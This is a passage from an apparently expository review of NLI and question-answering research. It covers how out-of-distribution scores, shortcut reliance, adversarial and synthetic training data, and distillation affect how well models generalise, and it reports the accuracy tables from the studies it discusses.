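| Model | ANLI, MultiNLI examples | ANLI, ANLI examples | WANLI, MultiNLI examples | WANLI, WANLI examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 33.5% | 33.5% | 38.2% | 38.0% |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 50.9% | 49.9% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
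| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 49.5% | 49.7% | 49.5% | 49.5% |

The target drop, meaning the performance a model loses when its examples come from the wrong dataset, is about zero. But the models did poorly on both tests whichever examples they were given, and LLaMA did no better than guessing on ANLI, so the result is not evidence of robustness. The small differences show that the models learned little about the particular dataset from a few examples.

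A score from a prompted model is best described by what the researchers know about how it was obtained, for example "accuracy on ANLI with three MultiNLI examples in the prompt".

### Does one OOD score predict another?

In December 2025, Boglioni and colleagues tested whether a model that does well on one unfamiliar test also does well on others. They used four sizes of OPT, from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, and three sizes of OLMo2, from 7 to 32 billion. They fine-tuned each model on 32, 64 or 128 examples from SNLI or MultiNLI, in three separate runs, and saved checkpoints during training. They scored these checkpoints on the training dataset's own test set and seven others.

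OOD scores often rise together just because a model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, they fitted a smooth curve f that predicts a checkpoint's score on OOD test d from its in-distribution score. The residual is what the curve fails to predict:

e(t, d) = OOD score(t, d) − f_d(in-distribution score(t))

Suppose we expect a checkpoint that scores 85% on MultiNLI to score 60% on HANS and 55% on ANLI. If it scores 64% and 52% instead, its residuals are +4 and −3. The partial correlation between two tests is the correlation between their residuals across all checkpoints. It is positive if checkpoints that do better than expected on one test tend to do so on the other.

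The partial correlations between tests showed no consistent pattern. The same two tests could have a positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations were no stronger in larger models, and they differed little between models trained on SNLI and models trained on MultiNLI.

Which model appears to generalise can depend on the test set. After training on 128 MultiNLI examples, OPT 30B and OLMo2 32B had final scores of 89.0% and 87.4% on MultiNLI. On SciTail, OPT scored 74.7% and OLMo2 53.7%. On ANLI, OPT scored 53.0% and OLMo2 68.3%. Chance is 50%, so a researcher who used only SciTail would have concluded that OPT generalises and OLMo2 doesn't, and one who used only ANLI would have concluded the reverse.

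The partial correlations themselves are weaker evidence. Every OPT model scored between 49% and 53% on ANLI, so the residuals there must be mostly noise, and noise will correlate positively with one test and negatively with another by chance. The method also measures whether two scores move together during a training run, but someone choosing between finished models needs to know whether the model that does better on one test also does better on another.

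In-distribution scores do not reliably predict OOD scores. Yuan and colleagues varied the size of T5, the number of training steps and examples, and how many of the model's weights they trained. On most of the language tasks, OOD scores rose steadily with in-distribution scores. But for models trained on MultiNLI and tested on ANLI, ANLI accuracy first fell as MultiNLI accuracy rose, then recovered.

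They suggest that models learn shortcuts such as word overlap early and the real task later. This is plausible, because ANLI's writers wanted to fool models that use those shortcuts, but the experiment didn't check which rules the models were using. Accuracy also stays between about 28% and 38% throughout the V, so much of the V may show models moving from guessing to systematic errors and then to slightly better than guessing.

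Averaging over several tests doesn't fully solve the problem. Liu, Kumar and colleagues found that wording the task as a natural-language prompt during fine-tuning improved average robustness when training data was scarce, but the advantage disappeared at about 1,000 NLI examples. Models trained on MultiNLI and tested on SNLI showed no gain in robustness at any point.

### From a low score to a shortcut

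A low score on HANS is the standard evidence that a model relies on word overlap. Delbari and Pilehvar (2025) propose another explanation in *Beyond Accuracy*. In an encoder model, the encoder turns a pair of sentences into a list of numbers, and a small classifier turns those numbers into a label. The encoder might represent the right distinction while the classifier draws its boundary in the wrong place.

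In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI, froze the encoder, and trained a new linear classifier on labelled items from each test set. They then scored this classifier on held-out items.

| Test | BERT's own accuracy | New linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| HANS | 65.0% | 95.6% |
| Stress test, numerical reasoning | 42.6% | 97.4% |
| Stress test, negation | 56.0% | 80.1% |
| SICK | 56.4% | 87.4% |

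Delbari and Pilehvar conclude that the encoder has the relevant knowledge and the original classifier fails to use it. Their two highest figures, on HANS and the numerical test, are the least convincing. HANS has only 30 templates, and a linear classifier can score well by learning which templates go with which label. The numerical test has artefacts that let three simple rules score above 80%. When Delbari and Pilehvar shuffled the labels as a control, accuracy on HANS fell to 56.2%. This shows that the classifier can't fit any set of labels, but it may still rely on an easy clue. The linear classifier did better on HANS when BERT had trained on more of MultiNLI, which gives their conclusion some support because the templates stayed the same.

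The negation result is better evidence. Those items are ordinary MultiNLI pairs with a phrase added, so they aren't built from a handful of templates. The new classifier did almost as well on them as on unaltered MultiNLI pairs (82.4%), so the added phrase evidently didn't destroy the information needed to label them. It may just have moved them all to a region where the old classifier's boundary was wrong.

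A misplaced boundary could also explain why HANS scores varied so much across the 100 BERT training runs that McCoy and colleagues compared. Delbari and Pilehvar compared a run that scored 67.6% on HANS with one that scored 52.8%. The linear classifier reached 95.5% and 95.0% respectively, so the two encoders seem to have been equally informative. But this comparison covers only two runs, and any reliance on templates would affect both.

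They also tried to remove a suspected cause of the shortcut, the uneven mix of labels at different levels of word overlap in MultiNLI's training data. They sorted the training items into 100 groups by word overlap and kept equal numbers of each label within each group, which left 235,000 of the 392,000 items. Training BERT on these raised its accuracy on HANS's non-entailment items from 32.4% to 48.8% but lowered it on entailment items from 97.7% to 79.1%. Because the overall score didn't improve, they doubt that the imbalance was the main cause of the bias.

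BERT gained 16 points on the half of HANS where the heuristic fails and lost 19 points on the half where it works, which suggests that it had become less likely to predict "entailment" in general. The imbalance probably caused part of the bias, but removing it didn't enable BERT to distinguish the two kinds of sentence.

A low score still matters because users receive the model's answers, not those of a classifier trained afterwards on labelled test items. But if such a classifier does well, the low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. A shortcut is a better explanation when the model makes the errors that the shortcut predicts on matched items, and when removing the pattern changes the model's answers.

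### From a high score to the absence of shortcuts

The opposite inference is that a model with good OOD scores doesn't use shortcuts. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested this directly for question answering. They took five widely downloaded models and several of their own, all trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They ranked the models by accuracy on five OOD datasets, and separately by reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question.

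To measure reliance on a shortcut, they split SQuAD's validation items into those the shortcut solves and those it doesn't, and calculated the relative fall in accuracy between the two groups. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Dataset used to rank the models | τ with the average shortcut ranking |
|---|---|
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
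| SQuAD's own validation set | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

TriviaQA and AdversarialQA agreed with the shortcut ranking slightly better than NewsQA did, but SQuAD's own validation set agreed with it far better than two of the five OOD datasets. Agreement was worst among the top models, where it matters most. Choosing the model that scores highest on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could mean choosing one that relies on shortcuts 23% more than the best model does.

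Training and OOD test datasets can share shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large separately on each OOD dataset and measured how much it relied on the same shortcuts. Training on TriviaQA or SearchQA made it rely on them about five times as much as training on SQuAD did. On TriviaQA or SearchQA, a shortcut learned from SQuAD may well raise a model's score.

The correlations come from a small group of models, so their exact values are uncertain. The measure of reliance also has a weakness, because questions that a shortcut can't solve may be harder. If they are, a better model will show a smaller fall for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. This could partly explain why SQuAD's own validation set did well.

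They did not extend the study to NLI because they knew of only three documented NLI shortcuts, the heuristics in HANS. That count omits the giveaway words, negation and hypothesis length that Gururangan and colleagues found in SNLI. NLI datasets also share shortcuts. Shortcuts learned from SNLI work even better on the version that GPT-4 wrote, so a good OOD score on that version would not be evidence of sound reasoning.

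A high score on a test set built to break one shortcut suggests that the model doesn't rely on that shortcut. For example, a model that scores well on both the entailment and non-entailment halves of HANS, without having trained on its templates, probably doesn't answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. It may still use shortcuts that HANS doesn't test, such as treating low word overlap as a sign of non-entailment.

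## Testing whether different training data improves generalisation

A model trained on SNLI or MultiNLI may fail a hard test because its training data contains shortcuts or too few difficult items. If so, the same model should generalise better when trained on data without that flaw. A fair test keeps the number of training items fixed and changes only the items themselves, because more data alone can raise a score. It also uses test sets that neither version of the training data was built to match.

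### Training on ANLI

Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on SNLI and MultiNLI, then replaced part of that data with an equal number of items from ANLI's training set. They did this once with a sample of the two older datasets and once with the full datasets. The table shows accuracy on the development sets.

| Training data | ANLI round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI, training genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
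| Sample of SNLI and MultiNLI | 45.1% | 26.1% | 27.1% | 92.5% | 89.8% |
| Same size, part replaced with ANLI | 72.6% | 42.9% | 42.0% | 92.3% | 90.3% |
| All of SNLI and MultiNLI | 48.0% | 24.8% | 31.1% | 93.2% | 90.8% |
| Same size, part replaced with ANLI | 73.3% | 42.4% | 40.5% | 93.3% | 90.8% |

The replacement raised ANLI scores by between 9 and 28 points and barely lowered scores on SNLI and MultiNLI. But ANLI is no longer an OOD test for a model trained on ANLI. Its development items came from the same collection rounds as its training items, so the model could learn the habits of ANLI's writers along with better inference. The SNLI and MultiNLI scores aren't OOD results either, because both versions of the training data include those datasets.

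The same problem affects a second experiment, in which Nie and colleagues compared training on verified model errors with training on the same number of unverified items. The verified errors improved ANLI scores much more. ANLI's development sets consist entirely of verified model errors, so the verified training items matched the test more closely, though they may well be better training data too.

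The NLI stress tests and SNLI-hard are better evidence, although this comparison doesn't hold training set size fixed. Nie and colleagues added ANLI to a training set of SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER, and tuned the models on each test's own development data. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 62.1% to 80.6% on numerical reasoning and from 81.6% to 85.9% on antonyms. On SNLI-hard and the other four stress tests, it changed by half a point or less. Nie and colleagues also list negation and word overlap among the tests that ANLI helps with, but RoBERTa gained only 0.3 points on negation and lost 0.5 on word overlap. The gain on numerical reasoning is plausible, since many of ANLI's Wikipedia items involve dates and ages.

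### Training on WANLI

For WANLI, Liu and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large on eight datasets that they had not used to build it.

| Test | MultiNLI (393,000 items) | MultiNLI, part replaced with WANLI (393,000) | MultiNLI plus WANLI (496,000) | WANLI alone (103,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 78.1% | 83.1% | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| ANLI | 32.4% | 36.5% | 36.8% | 41.1% |
| NLI Diagnostics | 68.5% | 71.0% | 71.6% | 72.7% |
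| QNLI | 52.7% | 77.0% | 68.4% | 81.4% |
| Winograd NLI | 56.1% | 61.9% | 60.1% | 67.3% |
| BIG-Bench NLI | 64.7% | 76.2% | 70.8% | 85.2% |
| NQ-NLI | 62.3% | 62.9% | 63.2% | 64.2% |
| FEVER-NLI | 68.3% | 71.1% | 70.8% | 70.1% |

The second column of scores keeps the training set the same size as the first, and its scores are higher on all eight tests. Training on WANLI alone gave even higher scores on seven of them, with about a quarter as many items as MultiNLI. Adding all of MultiNLI to WANLI lowered HANS accuracy from 89.3% to 82.0%, and only FEVER-NLI improved. Liu and colleagues suggest that extra data may not help when most of it is easy to learn. HANS scores can vary a lot between training runs, so the agreement across tests is stronger evidence than any single score.

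However, some of these tests are not neutral between the two datasets. McCoy and colleagues designed HANS around heuristics that MultiNLI supports, and the models that ANLI's annotators tried to fool were all trained on MultiNLI. A model trained on almost any other data might therefore do better on both tests than one trained on MultiNLI. The model trained on WANLI also scored only 41.1% on ANLI, about eight points above chance.

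QNLI's hypotheses are questions, and the label is entailment if the premise answers the question. WANLI's reviewers followed the same convention, so much of the 29-point gain on QNLI may come from this shared labelling rule.

NQ-NLI, which comes from search questions, and FEVER-NLI have no such obvious connection to either dataset. Training on WANLI alone raised both scores by 1.8 points. The score on Winograd NLI, which tests what pronouns refer to, rose by 11 points, and the score on BIG-Bench NLI, which combines four small entailment datasets, rose by 21. A model probably learns something more general from WANLI than from MultiNLI, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on the test.

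Liu and colleagues also replaced part of MultiNLI with ANLI's 163,000 items. This raised HANS accuracy by 1.8 points, compared with 5.0 when they used a smaller number of WANLI items instead, and slightly lowered accuracy on NLI Diagnostics. ANLI helped more on FEVER-NLI. Most other tests did not show the large gains seen on ANLI's own development sets.

Gupta and colleagues trained a much larger model, the 11-billion-parameter T5, on WANLI. It scored 78.3% on WANLI's own test, below the 85% they normally required before stress-testing a model, so they waived that rule and measured how far its accuracy fell on challenge sets. Its accuracy held up on all three parts of HANS, on the revised SNLI items and on SNLI-hard, where models trained on older NLI datasets had shown large drops.

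Measuring the drop in accuracy favours the WANLI-trained model, because WANLI's randomly chosen labels lower its in-distribution score. A model that scores 78.3% in distribution can score the same on SNLI-hard, and so show no drop, while getting more items wrong there than the SNLI-trained model, which scored 85.5%. Comparing accuracies on each challenge set directly would avoid this.

Training on a fully generated dataset can also give better results than training on WANLI on some tests. In *A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models* (2024), a language model wrote items in many genres, such as essays, Reddit titles and children's stories, with a balanced range of premise lengths and labels. A small T5 trained on these items did about 7% better on the TRUE benchmark than one trained on the best of MultiNLI, ANLI and WANLI. TRUE consists of 11 tasks, all unseen in training,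 that test whether a text is factually consistent with its source. The variety of genres may explain the gain, but the datasets also differ in who wrote them and how.

### Does trying to fool a model produce better training data?

ANLI differs from MultiNLI in its premises, instructions and pay, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of adversarial writing. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) isolated it with a randomised experiment in which participants wrote questions whose answers are phrases in a Wikipedia passage.

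Crowd workers were randomly assigned to one of three groups. One group tried to fool a BERT model, another tried to fool ELECTRA (a different encoder model), and the third worked without a model. All three received passages from the same pool of 10,000, wrote five questions per passage and earned the same base pay. The first two groups also earned 15 cents for each question that fooled the model.

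The researchers then matched the training sets passage by passage. For example, if three questions about a passage had fooled BERT, they took those three, three random ones from the same group, and three random ones from the group with no model. This gave three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on each set.

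| Test | Questions that fooled BERT | Random questions from the same group | Questions written without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial questions aimed at RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| SQuAD | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |

Training on adversarial data improved scores on the first two tests, which were also built with adversarial writing, and lowered them on the other three. With BERT in place of RoBERTa, training on ordinary questions led to significantly better scores than training on adversarial ones on 9 of 12 outside datasets. On BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, BERT scored 35.1% after training on ordinary questions and 23.5% after training on adversarial questions it had answered incorrectly.

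Training on only the questions that fooled a model usually led to worse generalisation than training on a random sample of questions from the same writers. One likely reason is that the questions that fooled a model were less varied. Only 50 of the held-out questions that fooled BERT began with "when", compared with 148 in the ordinary set of the same size. Wrong answers are another possible reason, because other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions.

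Mixing the adversarial questions with 23,100 existing ones reduced the disadvantage on several datasets. This is closer to how researchers usually train on ANLI.

### Twenty rounds instead of one

Kaushik and colleagues collected only one round of questions. Wallace and colleagues suspected that adversarial writing might need many rounds to cover a task properly, and tested this on NLI. Workers wrote hypotheses for ten passages from old books, using two labels, entailment and non-entailment. One group wrote without a model, one wrote against a fixed RoBERTa, and one wrote against a RoBERTa retrained after each round. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses over 20 rounds, and between 6,911 and 7,684 per group passed verification.

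The trained models were tested on items that researchers had written about the same passages without using a model. For the first four rounds, training on ordinary data gave the best results. By round 20, training on data from the regularly updated adversary gave 84.4% accuracy and 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary data, which implies about 79% accuracy for the latter. The ordinary set was slightly larger, so the adversarial data's lead did not come from having more items. Each adversarial item cost about twice as much, but accuracy from training on ordinary data had levelled off early, so doubling the budget for ordinary items would probably not have closed the gap.

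The benefit also carried over to ALBERT, a model the writers had never interacted with. After training on all 20 rounds, it scored 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with data from the fixed adversary and 85.8% with data from the updated one.

However, the training and test hypotheses were about the same ten passages. Models trained on each of the three kinds of data scored about the same on HANS and MultiNLI's unseen genres as the RoBERTa model they had started from. The 20 rounds improved the models' handling of new hypotheses about familiar premises, with no measurable gain on new premises. About 7,000 items on ten passages may be too few to change a model already trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER, so the experiment doesn't show what 20 rounds with thousands of passages would do.

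### Choosing 10,000 items

Stacey and colleagues looked for ways to improve generalisation when fine-tuning a commercial model, where each extra training item costs money and the training method is fixed. They kept the training set at 10,000 SNLI items, which cost about $5 for GPT-4o-mini, and replaced up to 500 items per label, or 15% in all. They averaged each result over five training runs. One researcher read 50 of the new items from several methods, rated their difficulty from 1 to 10 and counted the labels that looked wrong.

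| Replacement items | Change on Challenge tests | Change on Standard tests | Difficulty | Label errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI items the fine-tuned model got wrong | −0.23 | −1.01 | 5.9 | 54% |
| SNLI items it was least certain about | +1.45 | +0.65 | 5.3 | 24% |
| SNLI items the original model rated hardest | +0.84 | +0.29 | 4.4 | 16% |
| Generated, short and simple | −0.81 | +3.66 | 3.4 | 4% |
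| Generated, long and complex | +1.25 | +2.61 | 4.5 | 12% |

Ordinary SNLI items had a difficulty of 3.8 and 4% label errors. The results are for GPT-4o-mini.

The items the model misclassified were the hardest but also the worst labelled, possibly because they include nearly all the wrong labels in the candidate pool. The fine-tuned model gets about 92.5% of SNLI right, so it would misclassify about 750 of the 10,000 candidates. If 54% of those are mislabelled, they contain about 400 wrong labels, which is also the number expected in the whole pool if 4% of SNLI's labels are wrong. This calculation is rough, and the 54% and 4% figures come from only 50 items.

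Uncertainty sampling, which picks the items where the model's label probabilities have the highest entropy, avoids many of these labelling errors. When the model confidently rejects a wrong label, its probabilities have low entropy, so the method leaves that item out. The gain of 1.45 points on the Challenge tests wasn't statistically significant with five runs, but was in a separate experiment with 20 runs.

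Most of that gain came from COPA-NLI, where accuracy rose from 56.2% to 63.7%, or 86% of the total improvement. The average gain across the other five Challenge tests was about 0.25 points. Stacey and colleagues also tried joining three hypotheses about the same premise into one longer hypothesis, which contradicts the premise if any part does. That method gained 1.15 points, again almost entirely on COPA-NLI. Since COPA-NLI involves choosing the more plausible of two explanations, these methods may have changed how readily the model predicts "entailment" more than they improved its inference in general.

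Short, simple generated items had the opposite effect, with a large gain on the Standard tests and none on the Challenge average. Half of the Standard gain came from SciTail, where accuracy rose by nine points. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, SciTail accounted for almost all of a 2.25-point gain. SciTail scores are unstable, since swapping in different random SNLI items lowered GPT-4o-mini's SciTail score by three points, but a rise of nine to eleven points is probably real. Generating items in MultiNLI's genres gave no extra benefit on MultiNLI, so matching a test's subject matter seems less useful than one might expect.

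For the complex items, Stacey and colleagues asked the model to write four-sentence premises and hypotheses that depend on several parts of them. Gemini's Challenge average rose by 2.82 points. It improved on all six tests, which is better evidence of general improvement than a gain concentrated on COPA-NLI. But its new average of 68.7% was still about eight points below its score before any fine-tuning. Command R, which was trained on items written by GPT-4o-mini, lost 1.24 points.

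Longer premises account for part of the improvement. With GPT-4o-mini, long but simple items raised scores on ANLI's first two rounds as much as the complex ones did. On round 3, the simple items lowered accuracy by 2.8 points and the complex ones raised it by 2.0, so complexity seems to matter there.

Stacey and colleagues also checked the labels by having the model label each generated item eight times and keeping only items with eight identical labels. For the complex items, this check raised scores on the Challenge tests by 2.26 points. Without it, GPT-4o-mini would have scored lower after training on the complex items than after training on SNLI alone.

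Language models can also rewrite existing SNLI items. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), GPT-5 mini changed the premise so that the same hypothesis needed a different label, and two models checked the result. The encoder ELECTRA-small then trained on both original and rewritten items. Seeing one hypothesis with two labels should discourage it from relying on the hypothesis alone. The study measures consistency over pairs of original and rewritten items. If the same generator writes the training and test items, a gain in consistency partly reflects in-distribution performance, as with ANLI's development sets. Huang and colleagues' earlier finding that human edits of SNLI did not improve generalisation is another reason to test on outside data.

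*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) also uses ELECTRA-small, but it keeps SNLI's items and changes the training method. Studies that change only the training method can't show whether one dataset is better than another.

### Distillation and paraphrased items

In distillation, a small student model learns to reproduce the label probabilities of a larger teacher. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, published in September, tested whether different training items and weights help students generalise from MultiNLI to HANS and SNLI. The usual training loss is

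L = (1 − λ) × CE + λ × KL(teacher ‖ student)

The first term, cross-entropy, penalises the student for giving the correct label a low probability. The second penalises it for departing from the teacher's probabilities, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Kannangara and Dutta had GPT-4.1 mini write five paraphrases of each training item, varying style and sentence structure but keeping the label. They then measured how much the teacher's predictions differed across the six versions. If Dᵢ is the average difference between pairs of predictions for item i, the item's weight in the second term is proportional to

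wᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ / τ)

where τ controls how strongly disagreement lowers the weight. With τ = 1, an item on which the teacher never changes its prediction gets a weight of 1, and one with an average difference of 0.4 gets 0.67. The student therefore copies the teacher less where the teacher is sensitive to wording.

| Student and test | Ordinary distillation | With paraphrases | With paraphrases and weights |
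|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, MultiNLI | 82.0% | 85.3% | 84.7% |
| DeBERTa-v3, HANS | 52.3% | 61.0% | 61.5% |
| DeBERTa-v3, SNLI | 78.3% | 80.2% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5, MultiNLI | 81.9% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5, HANS | 51.7% | 52.8% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5, SNLI | 78.3% | 77.0% | 80.6% |

For the DeBERTa student, the paraphrases account for 8.6 of the 9.1 points gained on HANS. The weights added only half a point, less than the typical variation between runs. They helped the Qwen student more, especially on SNLI. Kannangara and Dutta report that the weighting kept at least 95% of the effective sample, so its small effect on DeBERTa isn't surprising.

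Training with paraphrases uses six versions of each original item, so some of its gain over ordinary distillation could come from having more training text. In a separate experiment with the full method, increasing the number of original items from 5,000 to 50,000 raised the DeBERTa student's HANS accuracy from 52.0% to 68.2%. Most of the early gain came between 8,000 and 10,000 items, where accuracy rose by more than eight points, so a comparison at a single size could be misleading.

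The weighting also can't detect a shortcut that the teacher applies consistently. If a teacher answers "entailment" to all six versions of an item because they all have high word overlap, its predictions agree and the item keeps its full weight. In their mathematical argument for the method, Kannangara and Dutta assume that the teacher's errors average out across paraphrases, which excludes this case. On HANS, which targets this bias, the best student scored only 61.5% in the main comparison.
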